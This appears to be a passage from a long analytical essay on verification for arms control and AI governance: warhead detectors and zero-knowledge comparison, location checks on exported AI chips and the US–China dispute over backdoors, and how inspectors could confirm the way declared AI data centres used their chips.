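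A second exercise, held at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment in December 2010, went worse. Each country played its real role. The British hosts had instructions to put security first and to respond to requests rather than volunteer help. The Norwegian inspectors got no building plans and no details of how the weapon container was made. They could not tell how someone might smuggle material out of the building, whether their seals would hold, or whether the host could fool the detector. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that they left without a workable inspection plan. Even a fully trustworthy detector would not have solved these problems, because the inspectors did not know enough about the room and the container around it.

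In 2012 the partners tested an improved barrier on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland. By 2015 it could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, where the team knew what each sample contained, but they had not worked out how to interpret its results for an unknown item at a working site.

A red light could mean a fake, a fault or a genuine item close to the threshold, and the data needed to tell them apart no longer exist. If the device wrongly shows red for 5% of genuine items, an honest host that presents 100 warheads should expect about five red lights. Measuring those five again would clear up random errors, but not an error caused by, for example, unusual shielding in one container.

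Faults are hard to trace for the same reason. American laboratories built two early prototypes of the Trilateral device in 1999 and 2000. Langner and colleagues report that the builders spent a lot of time tracing faults that appeared only in secure mode, when they had no diagnostic information. They suggested giving the host a private display of error codes, but the inspector would then need proof that the host could not use the display's connection to tamper with the device.

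### Picking one of many

Joint design, which both projects used, lets each side know what should be inside the device, but it doesn't prove that a particular unit follows the design. Units with simple electronics are easier to check because they have fewer places to hide an extra function. Old chips are easier to trust because they have fewer parts and nobody designed them with warhead inspections in mind.

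Random selection helps detect tampering with individual units. Suppose the host supplies ten units that should be identical, and the inspector randomly picks one for the measurement and takes the other nine apart. If the host rigged one unit, there is a 10% chance that the inspector will use it for the measurement, and a host that rigged more will certainly be caught. If the inspector can examine only three of the nine, the host does best by rigging two, which gives it about a 13% chance of having a rigged unit used without being caught. The method assumes that the inspector can recognise a rigged unit by examining it.

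The British-Norwegian box was built from removable modules for this purpose. The inspectors could ask the host to swap any module before use and then examine the removed one. After use they could examine every module except the one that had processed the data, because it might still hold secrets. Proposals for AI data centres apply the same principle to network devices.

The host can also do the selecting. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* describes detectors that the inspector builds. Each contains a material that scatters laser light in a pattern that would be very hard to copy, and the inspector privately records the patterns before handing the detectors over. The host can X-ray the detectors and destroy a few at random to look for anything hidden. The inspector later checks the patterns to make sure the host has returned the same detectors.

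Between visits, the parties rely on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container or a cabinet. At Sarov, the Americans could see on the video that the seals on the plutonium samples were the ones another Russian institute had applied. But a seal is useful only if there is no other way into the container or cabinet, and the Norwegian inspectors of 2010 could not judge whether there was one.

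### A measurement that hides its own result

An information barrier records secret warhead data and is meant to keep it from the inspector. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston published a method that avoids recording the secret data at all. They borrowed the idea from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

The device fires neutrons through the object at a set of detectors on the other side. Dense parts of the object stop more neutrons, so the counts form a kind of X-ray picture, which would be highly secret. Before the inspection, though, the host has privately loaded each detector with a starting count. The host chooses the starting counts so that a genuine warhead will bring every detector to the same total. Here is an invented example with three detectors and an agreed total of 1,000:

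| Detector | Starting count | Genuine item adds | Total | Fake adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Centre | 450 | 550 | 1,000 | 700 | 1,150 |
| Right | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 |

Neutron counts vary by chance, typically by about the square root of the total, or 32 here. The centre detector's excess of 150 is almost five times that, so the inspector can tell the item is fake. If the item is genuine, all three totals are close to 1,000, which anyone could have predicted without a warhead. The random scatter is also the same size for all three detectors, however much of the count came from the object, so the inspector learns nothing from it either.

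The host could cheat by choosing starting counts to suit the fake, in this case 700, 300 and 200. To prevent this, the inspector has the host prepare two sets of detectors, then decides at the last moment which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the item under inspection. If the sets differ, there is a 50% chance that each is used on the wrong object and the totals come out uneven. A host that tries this five times has about a 3% chance of never being caught, provided that the test always detects a mismatch.

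Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, calculate the host's chance of escaping detection when the test is less perfect. Suppose the host presents nine fakes alongside one reference warhead, and the test misses a mismatch 10% of the time. The host escapes if the inspector matches every set correctly by chance (probability 0.1) or if the test misses the mismatch (a further 0.9 × 0.1). The total is 0.19, and further rounds would reduce it.

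The same team tested the method on a hidden arrangement of steel and aluminium cubes, which stood in for the warhead. Their detectors contained droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so there were no electronics to tamper with. When the object matched the reference, the seven totals were flat apart from the expected scatter. The test clearly exposed a reversed arrangement, an extra steel cube and a missing one.

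Replacing one steel cube with aluminium was harder to detect. A result that uneven would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time, so the team recommended a stricter criterion or more measurements. The experiment used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so it supports the principle but gives little indication of how small a change the method could detect in a real warhead.

### What the method still assumes

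Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues reviewed the idea for Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. They liked the inspector's last-minute choice and thought it would be useful with other kinds of detector too. But they saw no way to avoid needing a genuine reference warhead, because the test shows only that objects are alike, so a set of identical empty containers would pass.

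They also worried about accidents. In the example above, if the neutron source failed to switch on, the inspector would read 700, 450 and 200, and could subtract each from 1,000 to recover the secret picture. A slightly misaligned object would show up as edges in the totals. Philippe and colleagues see some advantage in a cheating host risking its own secrets, since this may deter cheating, but an honest host runs the same risk whenever something goes wrong. Marleau and colleagues suggest shuffling the detectors before anyone reads them, so that the inspector can see that a total is wrong but not where it came from.

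Other physical methods also need a reference. In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, the host puts a filter of secret composition in the neutron beam along with the object. The inspector sees only the combined effect of filter and object, and checks whether it is the same for the reference and the item under inspection. To get the reference, the two parties arrive unannounced at a missile base, pick a weapon at random, and keep it in joint custody until they have taken it apart.

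This is a sensible way to find a real warhead, because to cheat, the host would have had to put dummies on its working missiles in advance. Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013) mentions a variant that does not depend on a single reference. The inspector adds several warheads from deployed missiles to the group, and if all the items match, they are all real.

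Both versions require access to missile bases, which Russia closed to American inspectors in 2022. The method of Glaser and his co-authors also requires a trusted reference at every later comparison, so the parties might have to guard it together for years. Each type of warhead would need its own reference.

### Tracking warheads instead of measuring them

Governments have not yet used any of these systems in a treaty, according to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), a report from a research centre in Vienna. The centre brought together 25 diplomats, officials and military experts from all the UN's regional groups for a three-day workshop that included a simulated negotiation on verifying warheads. Much of the discussion concerned a system that does not measure the warhead's radiation.

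The Warhead Passport system gives each warhead an electronic record of its identity, location and status, and the host shares a hash of the record instead of the record. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from data. Any change to the data produces a different code, and nobody can calculate the data from the code. If the host later reveals a record, the inspector can recalculate the hash to check whether the host has altered it. The host would have to add a secret random number to each record before hashing it. Otherwise, a rival who knew that a warhead was at one of 50 bases could calculate all 50 codes and see which one matched.

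The hash proves that the host has not changed a warhead's declared history, but that history could have been false from the start. The passport design relies on the effort needed to invent a false history consistent with everything the other side already knows from its own intelligence. That argument is stronger against a large deception than against a few hidden warheads.

The participants favoured starting with a modest agreement and adding to it. Their plan combined an initial declaration, inspections and electronic tracking, with extra inspections if the records disagreed. For plutonium and uranium, they proposed letting the owner change the material's shape before inspectors measured it. This would protect the design but remove some of the evidence that the material had come from a weapon.

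Participants in the exercise disagreed about who should see the records. Those from countries without nuclear weapons objected to checks that only the nuclear powers would carry out on each other, because everyone else would have to trust the results. The others had to consider that a record they might show to a nuclear-armed rival could be too sensitive to show to a country without nuclear weapons. The exercise put no real secrets at risk, so it is weak evidence of what governments would accept.

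*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) also proposes exchanging protected data, in this case for shorter-range weapons that past treaties left out. It notes that physical zero-knowledge systems often need specialised hardware and measurements the parties can use only once. Exchanging data is cheaper and less intrusive, but someone would eventually have to check that a record belonged to a real warhead. A UN group of technical experts on verifying nuclear disarmament is expected to begin work in 2027.

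## AI chips: location checks and the fear of hidden controls

Unlike governments that argue over warhead detectors, the United States and China have not even agreed to look for a monitoring method for AI chips that both can trust. American export controls limit which chips Chinese companies may buy, but the US government can't see where a chip goes after the sale. Many in Washington therefore want the chips to report their locations to help enforce the limits. An American company designs most of these chips, so foreign customers would have to accept monitoring from the inspector's side inside machines they depend on, and the Chinese government can't see everything the chips might do.

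### Where the chips go

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Nvidia, the leading designer, long played down smuggling. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit that wants tighter controls, quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as having said there was "no evidence" of diversion. But on 3 December 2026 Huang told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He blamed a supply chain too complicated to track, in which the chips reached China through "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

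In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars to China. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that a November 2025 indictment described smuggling through Thailand and Malaysia. A senator's office, quoted in *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks with deals above $100 million each. Charges do not prove smuggling, and the senator was promoting his own anti-smuggling bill. Huang's admission is stronger evidence because it went against his company's interest.

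The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows why the total is hard to establish. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that C4ADS, a nonprofit that studies illicit trade, linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed but identified only $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips moving along the regional trade routes it examined. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Earlier in 2026 Huang said Nvidia had "counted every one" of the chips Megaspeed had deployed, but a count shows only where the chips were on the day of the visit. In December he said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling, but that its general counsel had stopped sales to Megaspeed after Nvidia could not carry out some inspections of shipments.

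Another kind of evidence comes from the AI models themselves. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study of models whose Chinese developers had published the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The study found patterns suggesting that the developers had used Blackwell chips, a generation the United States bars from China. If the method is sound, it identifies the kind of chip but not its location, since a developer could have rented the same chips in Malaysia.

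### What a quick reply proves

Suppose a seller uses a server in Singapore to check that a chip is in a Malaysian data centre. The chip contains a secret key, and the server has the matching public key. The server sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the signature. The server then stops the clock and checks the signature with the public key. Because the number is new, nobody could have prepared the signature in advance.

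The reply time sets a limit on the distance. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. In a round trip of 10 milliseconds, the signal can have spent at most 5 going each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km:

distance ≤ 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km

Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there could not reply over fibre in less than 26 milliseconds. A smuggler might leave a computer in Malaysia to intercept the question, but without the key it would have to forward the number to the chip in Hong Kong and wait for the answer, so intercepting the question could only add to the delay.

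The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables bend, network equipment is slow and signing takes time. If signing always takes at least 4 of the 10 milliseconds, the server can subtract those 4 and reduce the limit to 600 km. But if someone makes the chip sign faster, the chip could be more than 600 km away.

How useful a reply is depends on where the server stands:

| Server | Round trip | Chip is within | Could the chip be in mainland China? |
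|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 10 ms | 1,000 km | No |
| Singapore | 30 ms | 3,000 km | Yes |
| Hanoi | 10 ms | 1,000 km | Yes |
| Hanoi | 1 ms | 100 km | No |

These figures are for ordinary fibre. Radio and laser links can carry a signal at nearly 300 km per millisecond, which raises each limit by half. The 10-millisecond reply to Singapore would still rule out mainland China, but the 1-millisecond reply to Hanoi would not, because the border is only about 140 km away.

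A slow reply proves very little, because the chip may be in China or the network may be busy. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, since one fast reply is enough to show that the chip is nearby. If congestion independently delays one reply in ten, it will delay five in a row only once in 100,000 times. But an overloaded cable would slow all five, and a chip that doesn't reply at all may be switched off.

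Even a fast reply shows only that something holding the key is within range. If smugglers managed to copy the key out of a chip, a cheap computer in Malaysia could reply in its place. The check also doesn't show who is using the chip or what for. A Chinese company can rent chips abroad over the internet without importing any, and the check would correctly show that those chips are abroad. On 16 November 2026 the Trump administration moved to limit chip sales to foreign data centres that plan to offer Chinese companies such access, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

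A location check also can't bring a chip back. If the server checks the chip's location once a month, a smuggler can move it the day after a check and have weeks before anyone notices. The seller can then refuse further orders, but the missing chip keeps working unless somebody can shut it off remotely. People who want location checks therefore have a reason to want a remote shut-off as well, and buyers have a reason to suspect that the chips contain one.

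### The summons over the H20

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a weaker chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* translates the regulator's concern as "vulnerabilities and backdoors". A backdoor is a hidden way to get into a device or control it.

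According to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the regulator said American lawmakers had called for tracking and location features in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were already mature. It told Nvidia to explain itself and submit proof.

Nvidia replied that its products had no backdoors allowing remote access or control, Qian (2025) reported the next day in *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*. Ma (2025), in *Zero tolerance for chips with security risks*, quotes Chinese experts who defended the summons but said a confirmed backdoor would be a huge blow to Nvidia's worldwide business. That is perhaps the best reason to believe Nvidia, since it would be risking its customers everywhere to control a chip it sold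 only in China.

The regulator was right about the lawmakers, who had introduced a bill on location checks in May. But that bill concerned future exports, so it was not evidence about a chip already on sale.

Within two weeks Beijing was urging companies to avoid the H20, most strongly for government and national security work (Bloomberg Government, *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot*, 2025). Fear of a backdoor would explain starting with such work, but so would a desire to create a market for Chinese chipmakers. Tilly Zhang, an analyst quoted in The Decoder's *China raises security concerns over Nvidia's H20 chips*, thought Nvidia's chips had become "dispensable" for China and therefore easy to use in bargaining.

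### Looking for a switch that may not exist

A buyer can prove that a chip has a hidden function by finding one, but cannot easily prove that the chip has none. Nvidia chips of the H20's generation have about 80 billion transistors. A hidden switch might need a few thousand of them, which is fewer than one in ten million. To look for it, an examiner would have to strip the chip layer by layer and photograph each layer under an electron microscope, which destroys the chip. The examiner would then have to work out what the circuits do without the designer's drawings.

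Taking apart a random sample helps to catch a rigged warhead detector, but it is less useful for chips. A switch built into the design would be in every chip, so the examiner would have no clean one for comparison.

Testing the chip from outside can't rule out a hidden switch either. The switch might respond only to one secret 128-bit number, and trying every possible number at a billion guesses a second would take about 10²² years. Part of the chip's behaviour also depends on firmware, which is low-level software. Nvidia can update it, and could add a function after the buyer had finished testing.

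Disconnecting the chips from the internet would block a remote shutdown command, but it would also block a location check. A designer could instead make the chips stop working unless they regularly received permission to continue. Disconnecting them would then trigger the shutdown, although a buyer who ran a few chips offline for long enough would discover this.

Nvidia's denial is weak evidence, because a company that had installed a switch would deny it too. Nvidia could also be sincere but mistaken if someone else had tampered with the design, and an American law could later compel it to add a switch. Nvidia could offer better evidence by opening its designs to Chinese examiners, but that would reveal its trade secrets to a country whose companies compete with it. This is a commercial version of the transparency-security trade-off. China is in the position of a host in a warhead inspection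 who has no good way to certify the device.

### The Chip Security Act

On 8 May 2025, Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill that worried Beijing, and four Republicans and four Democrats introduced a House version a week later. The Senate text, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export, using "feasible and appropriate" techniques. Licensed exporters would have to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, was held by the wrong customer or had been tampered with.

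The 2025 text did not require a shut-off, but it told the Commerce Department to study further mechanisms for up to a year, including ways to verify what work a chip was doing and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The department had to examine whether each method might create new vulnerabilities. Within two years of finishing the study, it would have to require any mechanism it judged appropriate. The department could have ordered a remote shut-off without another vote in Congress, so a Chinese buyer had some reason to worry about later chips.

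Later drafts gave exporters more choice about how to check. One, published by the House Rules Committee, also accepted regular audits at the customer's site. The committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a 2026 version, begins with an assessment of possible mechanisms in consultation with the public.

Politicians of both parties support the bill, as do advocacy groups that want to keep advanced chips out of China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to a letter of support published by American Compass, a conservative research group. Firms that sell location technology, which would presumably gain customers from the bill, also support it. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, strongly opposes it, arguing that "complex, costly, and unproven security features" could undermine trust in American chips, as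 quoted in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the measure in the annual defence bill. This was the last approval it needed, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass the bill, which it has done every year for half a century. Eastland says the measure requires either location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported chips. Congress had not released the final wording by 4 December, so buyers could not yet tell whether it kept the study of ways to modify a chip.

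### Nvidia's own location software

Nvidia had meanwhile built much of the technology that its industry association called unproven. In December 2025 it introduced software, later named Fleet Intelligence, that estimates chips' locations partly from network delays. In May, NVIDIA (2026) presented it on its technical blog as a way for operators to monitor and optimise large numbers of chips.

The customer installs a program that sends data from the chips to Nvidia's cloud service. Jacobs reported in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the program is open source, so customers can examine it, and that it cannot disable a chip. Jacobs doubted that it would do much to prevent smuggling, because customers could decline to install it.

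Nvidia has since made the software harder to decline. On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang's closed-door questioning in the House, it said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use the software, and promised physical inspections after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia did not say how it would enforce the rule or punish customers who broke it.

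The software covers more than 100,000 chips. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that on Blackwell and newer chips, the software can confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine and its configuration intact. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H20 and H200, works with the software but lacks this check.

Fleet Intelligence weakens the argument that location checks are technically infeasible. But so far it has mostly monitored customers who agreed to use it, so it doesn't show that the checks work against a determined smuggler.

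### The H200 chips in Hong Kong

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell China the H200, a Hopper chip considerably more powerful than the H20. A rule published on 15 January 2026 let the Commerce Department consider sales case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the number of chips sold to American customers for domestic use. Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips' performance and security.

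The chips therefore had to travel from the factory in Taiwan through the United States before going to China, as Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* explains. US officials could use the stop to confirm that the chips matched the licence. But the stop would do little to reassure a buyer who feared American tampering.

The US government approved ten Chinese companies as buyers, and the Chinese government then restricted the imports. By November 2026 several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 were held in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, but did not explain why. It had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the previous quarter.

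Security fears alone don't explain Beijing's restrictions well. If the government had thought the United States could shut off the H200 remotely, it would probably not have let leading companies install tens of thousands of the chips. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* attributes the limits to Beijing's wish to depend less on American technology. Such dependence carries the risk of a remote shut-off, but also of an ordinary ban on further sales, which Washington had already imposed more than once.

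Licensed chip sales to China have stopped, so location checks now matter mostly for data centres in other countries. The owners of those data centres have to decide whether to accept the monitoring, although the dispute is between Washington and Beijing.

### Harmless, dangerous or bad for sales

The claim that location checks are harmless is fairly convincing when a check involves only the exchange of a random number and a signature. The seller learns roughly where the chip is, which an honest customer has already disclosed. Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including power use, how busy the chips are and how fast they exchange data. An analyst might infer from these records when a company was training a large model, which is the sort of leak Daley warned about.

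The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argues that mandatory mechanisms would give attackers a new way into chips. It cites the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that let the American government listen to calls. An AT&T researcher found a serious flaw in it in 1994, and only one commercial phone used the chip. But the flaw let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access, so it is better evidence that smugglers may evade a location check than that hackers will take over the chips. The paper's argument is much stronger against a shut-off mechanism, because anyone who stole the ability to trigger it could stop data centres in many countries at once.

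It is harder to judge whether location checks push buyers towards Chinese chips. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 26% in 2021 to 7.6% in the first nine months of 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot* (2025). Nobody required location checks during that period, so American bans and Chinese competition must explain most of the fall. Buyers in Southeast Asia or the Gulf have more freedom to choose, and some may dislike the monitoring. The 2025 bill suggests that they could get looser export rules and larger shipments in return for accepting checks. Nvidia's new requirement for foreign cloud companies should provide the first real evidence of how buyers respond.

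The buyer could remove some of the risk by putting its own computer between the chip and the seller's server. This computer would combine the server's random number with one of its own and give the chip only a hash of the two. The chip would sign the hash, and the buyer's computer would send the server the signature and its own random number, so that the server could recalculate the hash and check the signature. The server could not hide a command in its random number, because it could not predict what the chip would receive. If the signature scheme allowed only one valid signature for each message, the chip could not hide data in the signature either.

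The extra step would take far less than a millisecond, so it would hardly change the distance limit. This arrangement would let a buyer accept a location check without trusting the seller's server, but it would not rule out a switch triggered by a timer inside the chip.

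## Declared AI data centres: proving how computing power was used

A location check can show which country a chip is in, but not what the chip is computing. Daley works through a deliberately demanding agreement that would depend on knowing this. Under it, the United States and China would promise to declare in advance every AI training run that uses more than a set amount of computation, and neither could carry out such a run without letting the other monitor it.

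Both countries could still build whatever AI they liked, but each would have warning of the other's large runs and would not have to prepare for secret ones. Daley thinks both might want this as long as neither expects a short lead in AI to become permanent. A government that expected a permanent lead would have little reason to join, however good the monitoring was.

A technical body run jointly by the two governments would receive records of chip use, compare them with lists of chips, and request managed access if the records and lists did not match.

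How closely it would have to look depends on the threshold and the size of the data centre. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each completing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The whole site completes 4 × 10¹⁹ a second, so it reaches the threshold in

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

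An operator that secretly used 5% of the chips would need about 580 days to reach the threshold. The inspector could therefore leave a few percent of the capacity unexplained for some months without much risk. In a data centre 20 times as large, the same 5% would reach the threshold in 29 days, so inspectors would have to be more exact as data centres grew.

### What the inspector needs and the host hides

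*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspector's task into four parts. The inspector must confirm that the declared work happened as the host described it, that it complied with the rules, that the chips in known data centres did nothing else, and that there are no large hidden data centres. The first three parts concern data centres the inspector already knows about, while finding hidden ones takes different tools. A host that wanted to cheat would choose the part where detection was least likely, so strong checks on two of these three would not make up for a weak check on the other.

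The evidence for each part can also reveal things the agreement does not cover.

| What the inspector needs to learn | What the same evidence could reveal |
|---|---|
| How many chips there are and how they connect | How fast the country could mobilise computing power, and where its bottlenecks are |
| When the chips are busy | Which sites do military or intelligence work |
| Whether the declared program produced the declared model | The model's weights, the training data and the developer's methods |
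| What the data centre sends out | Customers' data and government secrets |

Daley places these data centres somewhere between missile silos and the fermenters of the biological weapons dispute. They are large, use a lot of power and are hard to move, which makes them easier to find. But the same chips can train a forbidden model one week and serve ordinary customers the next, so an inspector who has found the building still has the harder task of establishing how its chips were used.

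### Inspectors, chip records and power sensors

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, four include mechanisms built into the chips, and three include re-running some of the declared work. Koopmanschap and Barten consider known data centres the manageable part of the problem, because inspectors who were still in doubt could have the power cut off. This is technically true, but their analysis leaves out politics, and a government is unlikely to accept a shutdown of its main data centres just because an inspector is unsure.

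Inspectors could start work soonest. They can count chips, trace cables and check seals, but they can't tell what a chip is computing by looking at it. Interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers would help reveal this. Baker and colleagues call both measures relatively simple, but note that their success depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal those employees are.

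Records from the chips would show much more. Some AI chips, including Nvidia's H100, support confidential computing, which runs a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot read. The chip can sign a statement about which software it ran, so an inspector could in principle check the program without seeing the data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates the feature as needing more research before governments could rely on it for this purpose.

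The two countries would also have different reasons to distrust the chips' records. China would have to rely on chips that an American company designed. The United States would be concerned that Chinese engineers could work undisturbed on the chips in Chinese buildings, and that some of those chips would be Chinese designs.

A sensor outside the chip avoids some of this, because the inspector can build it and the host's software never handles the readings. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of work. A statistical model learned the sensor readings typical of permitted work (answering prompts and sitting idle) and flagged anything different. On the test day it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and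 raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

These are strong results for a single chip running a very small model (168 million parameters). One false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 11,000 false alarms an hour in a data centre with 100,000 chips, so inspectors would have to combine the signals somehow. The true rate could also be quite different, because the chip was active for only half an hour of those 8.8 hours.

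The method depends on a reference recording of permitted work, which the inspector has to make on the host's machine. If the recording is faulty, the monitor can miss training. Kimpson compares the need for a sound recording to the need for a genuine reference warhead in a template inspection. The remedies are to watch the host closely during the recording, to record on several days, and to test the monitor occasionally with training that the inspector knows about. More than one day is needed because a monitor based on a single day's recording flagged, on average, 29% of the same permitted work on other days.

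An alarm shows only that the chip did something the host had not declared, not that the work was training, and the host may have an innocent explanation. Measuring how much computation took place is harder still. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that a power meter alone limits hidden computation only weakly. Re-running the declared work, they found, would help much only if inspectors had reliable readings of the chips' clock speeds, which they cannot yet get.

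### Re-running a sample of the work

An inspector can also check a declaration by repeating part of the work and comparing the results. Repeating a whole training run would take as much computing power as the original, so the host would save copies of the model during training and the inspector would choose a few stretches between saved copies to repeat. Repeating 1% of the 29-day run above would occupy 1,000 similar chips for 29 days.

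Rounding complicates the comparison because it can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. AI chips split long sums among many small circuits, and the order of the additions can depend on the chip, the software and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). Two runs of the same computation can therefore give slightly different answers even when nobody cheats, and an inspector who allows for small differences may miss some cheating.

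*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that most of these differences disappear if the inspector knows enough about the original run. Outputs matched in every bit when the chip model, software, number format, batch size and division of work among chips were the same. The exceptions came from a few software routines that add partial results in whatever order they arrive.

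The inspector may not need the same chips as the host. Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, and tested it on a model with four billion parameters. Most of the information the program needs stays the same, so the host would mainly have to record the batch size at each step.

Cankaya tested inference (finished models producing answers), not training, so the result is more directly useful for checking what a data centre did for its customers than for checking the training run in Daley's example.

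Someone also has to do the re-running, and they need the model and the data. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a neutral data centre that the parties would build, maintain and guard together. It would receive the host's secrets, run the checks and release only the result, much like the information barrier in a warhead inspection. The host would already have sent the inspector a hash of the original data, so the host could not substitute other data later. Unlike a warhead detector, which measures one object for a few minutes, the data centre would hold copies of some of the most valuable models in the world.

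| Tool | What the inspector has to trust | What the host has to trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and interviews | That the staff tell the truth | That the visitors are not spies | Available now, with uncertain results |
| Records from the chips | That the chip reports accurately | That the chip has no hidden functions | The feature exists but needs more research |
| Power sensors | The sensor and the reference recording | That the sensor records only what was agreed | Tested on single chips |
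| Network taps | That all traffic passes through the tap | That the tap passes on only what was agreed | Designs and simulations |
| Re-running samples | That the facility repeats the work correctly | That the facility keeps the model and data secret | Exact matches for inference; the facility is a proposal |

### A gateway that sends only hashes

The most detailed attempt to divide up this trust concerns network taps, which copy data as it passes along a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway through which all traffic between an AI data centre and the outside world would pass. The inspector would get only a hash of the traffic, much as with the records in the Warhead Passport system.

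Some fields in a network packet can take almost any value, which leaves room for hidden messages. The gateway first overwrites these fields, often with random numbers, and sends the packets on a fixed schedule.

If either side chose the random numbers alone, it could use them to send its own messages. Each side therefore has a device that picks a number and commits to it before either number is revealed. The gateway combines the two bit by bit, writing 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. If the host picked 1011 and the inspector picked 0110, the result is 1101. As long as one side picks at random, the result is random, whatever the other side picks.

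A processor then calculates a hash for each block of packets. Each block must be long enough that the inspector can't discover its contents by hashing every likely message and looking for a match. The hashes leave on a separate optical fibre, and a splitter in that fibre sends part of the light to the host. The host still has the original traffic, so it can calculate the hashes itself and confirm that the inspector received only those hashes. A splitter is a passive optical device with no software, so both sides can trust it much more easily than a computer.

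| Part of the system | Who relies on it | How the other side is protected |
|---|---|---|
| Processor that calculates the hashes | Inspector | The host gets a copy of every hash and can recalculate it |
| Unit that controls when the hashes leave | Host | The inspector can check that the hashes came through unchanged |
| Random number devices | Each side relies on its own | Neither side controls the combined number |
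| Unit that cleans up the packets | Neither side has to trust it blindly | Both can watch its output through splitters |
| Optical splitters and isolators | Both | The host can read the signal but cannot interfere with the inspector's line |

Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random. For each one, the host sends the original inputs and outputs to the secure facility, which repeats the work, rebuilds the traffic and calculates the hash again. A match shows that the host's record agrees with what passed through the gateway. If the inspector checks k records and a share p of all records is false, the chance of finding at least one false record is

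1 − (1 − p)^k

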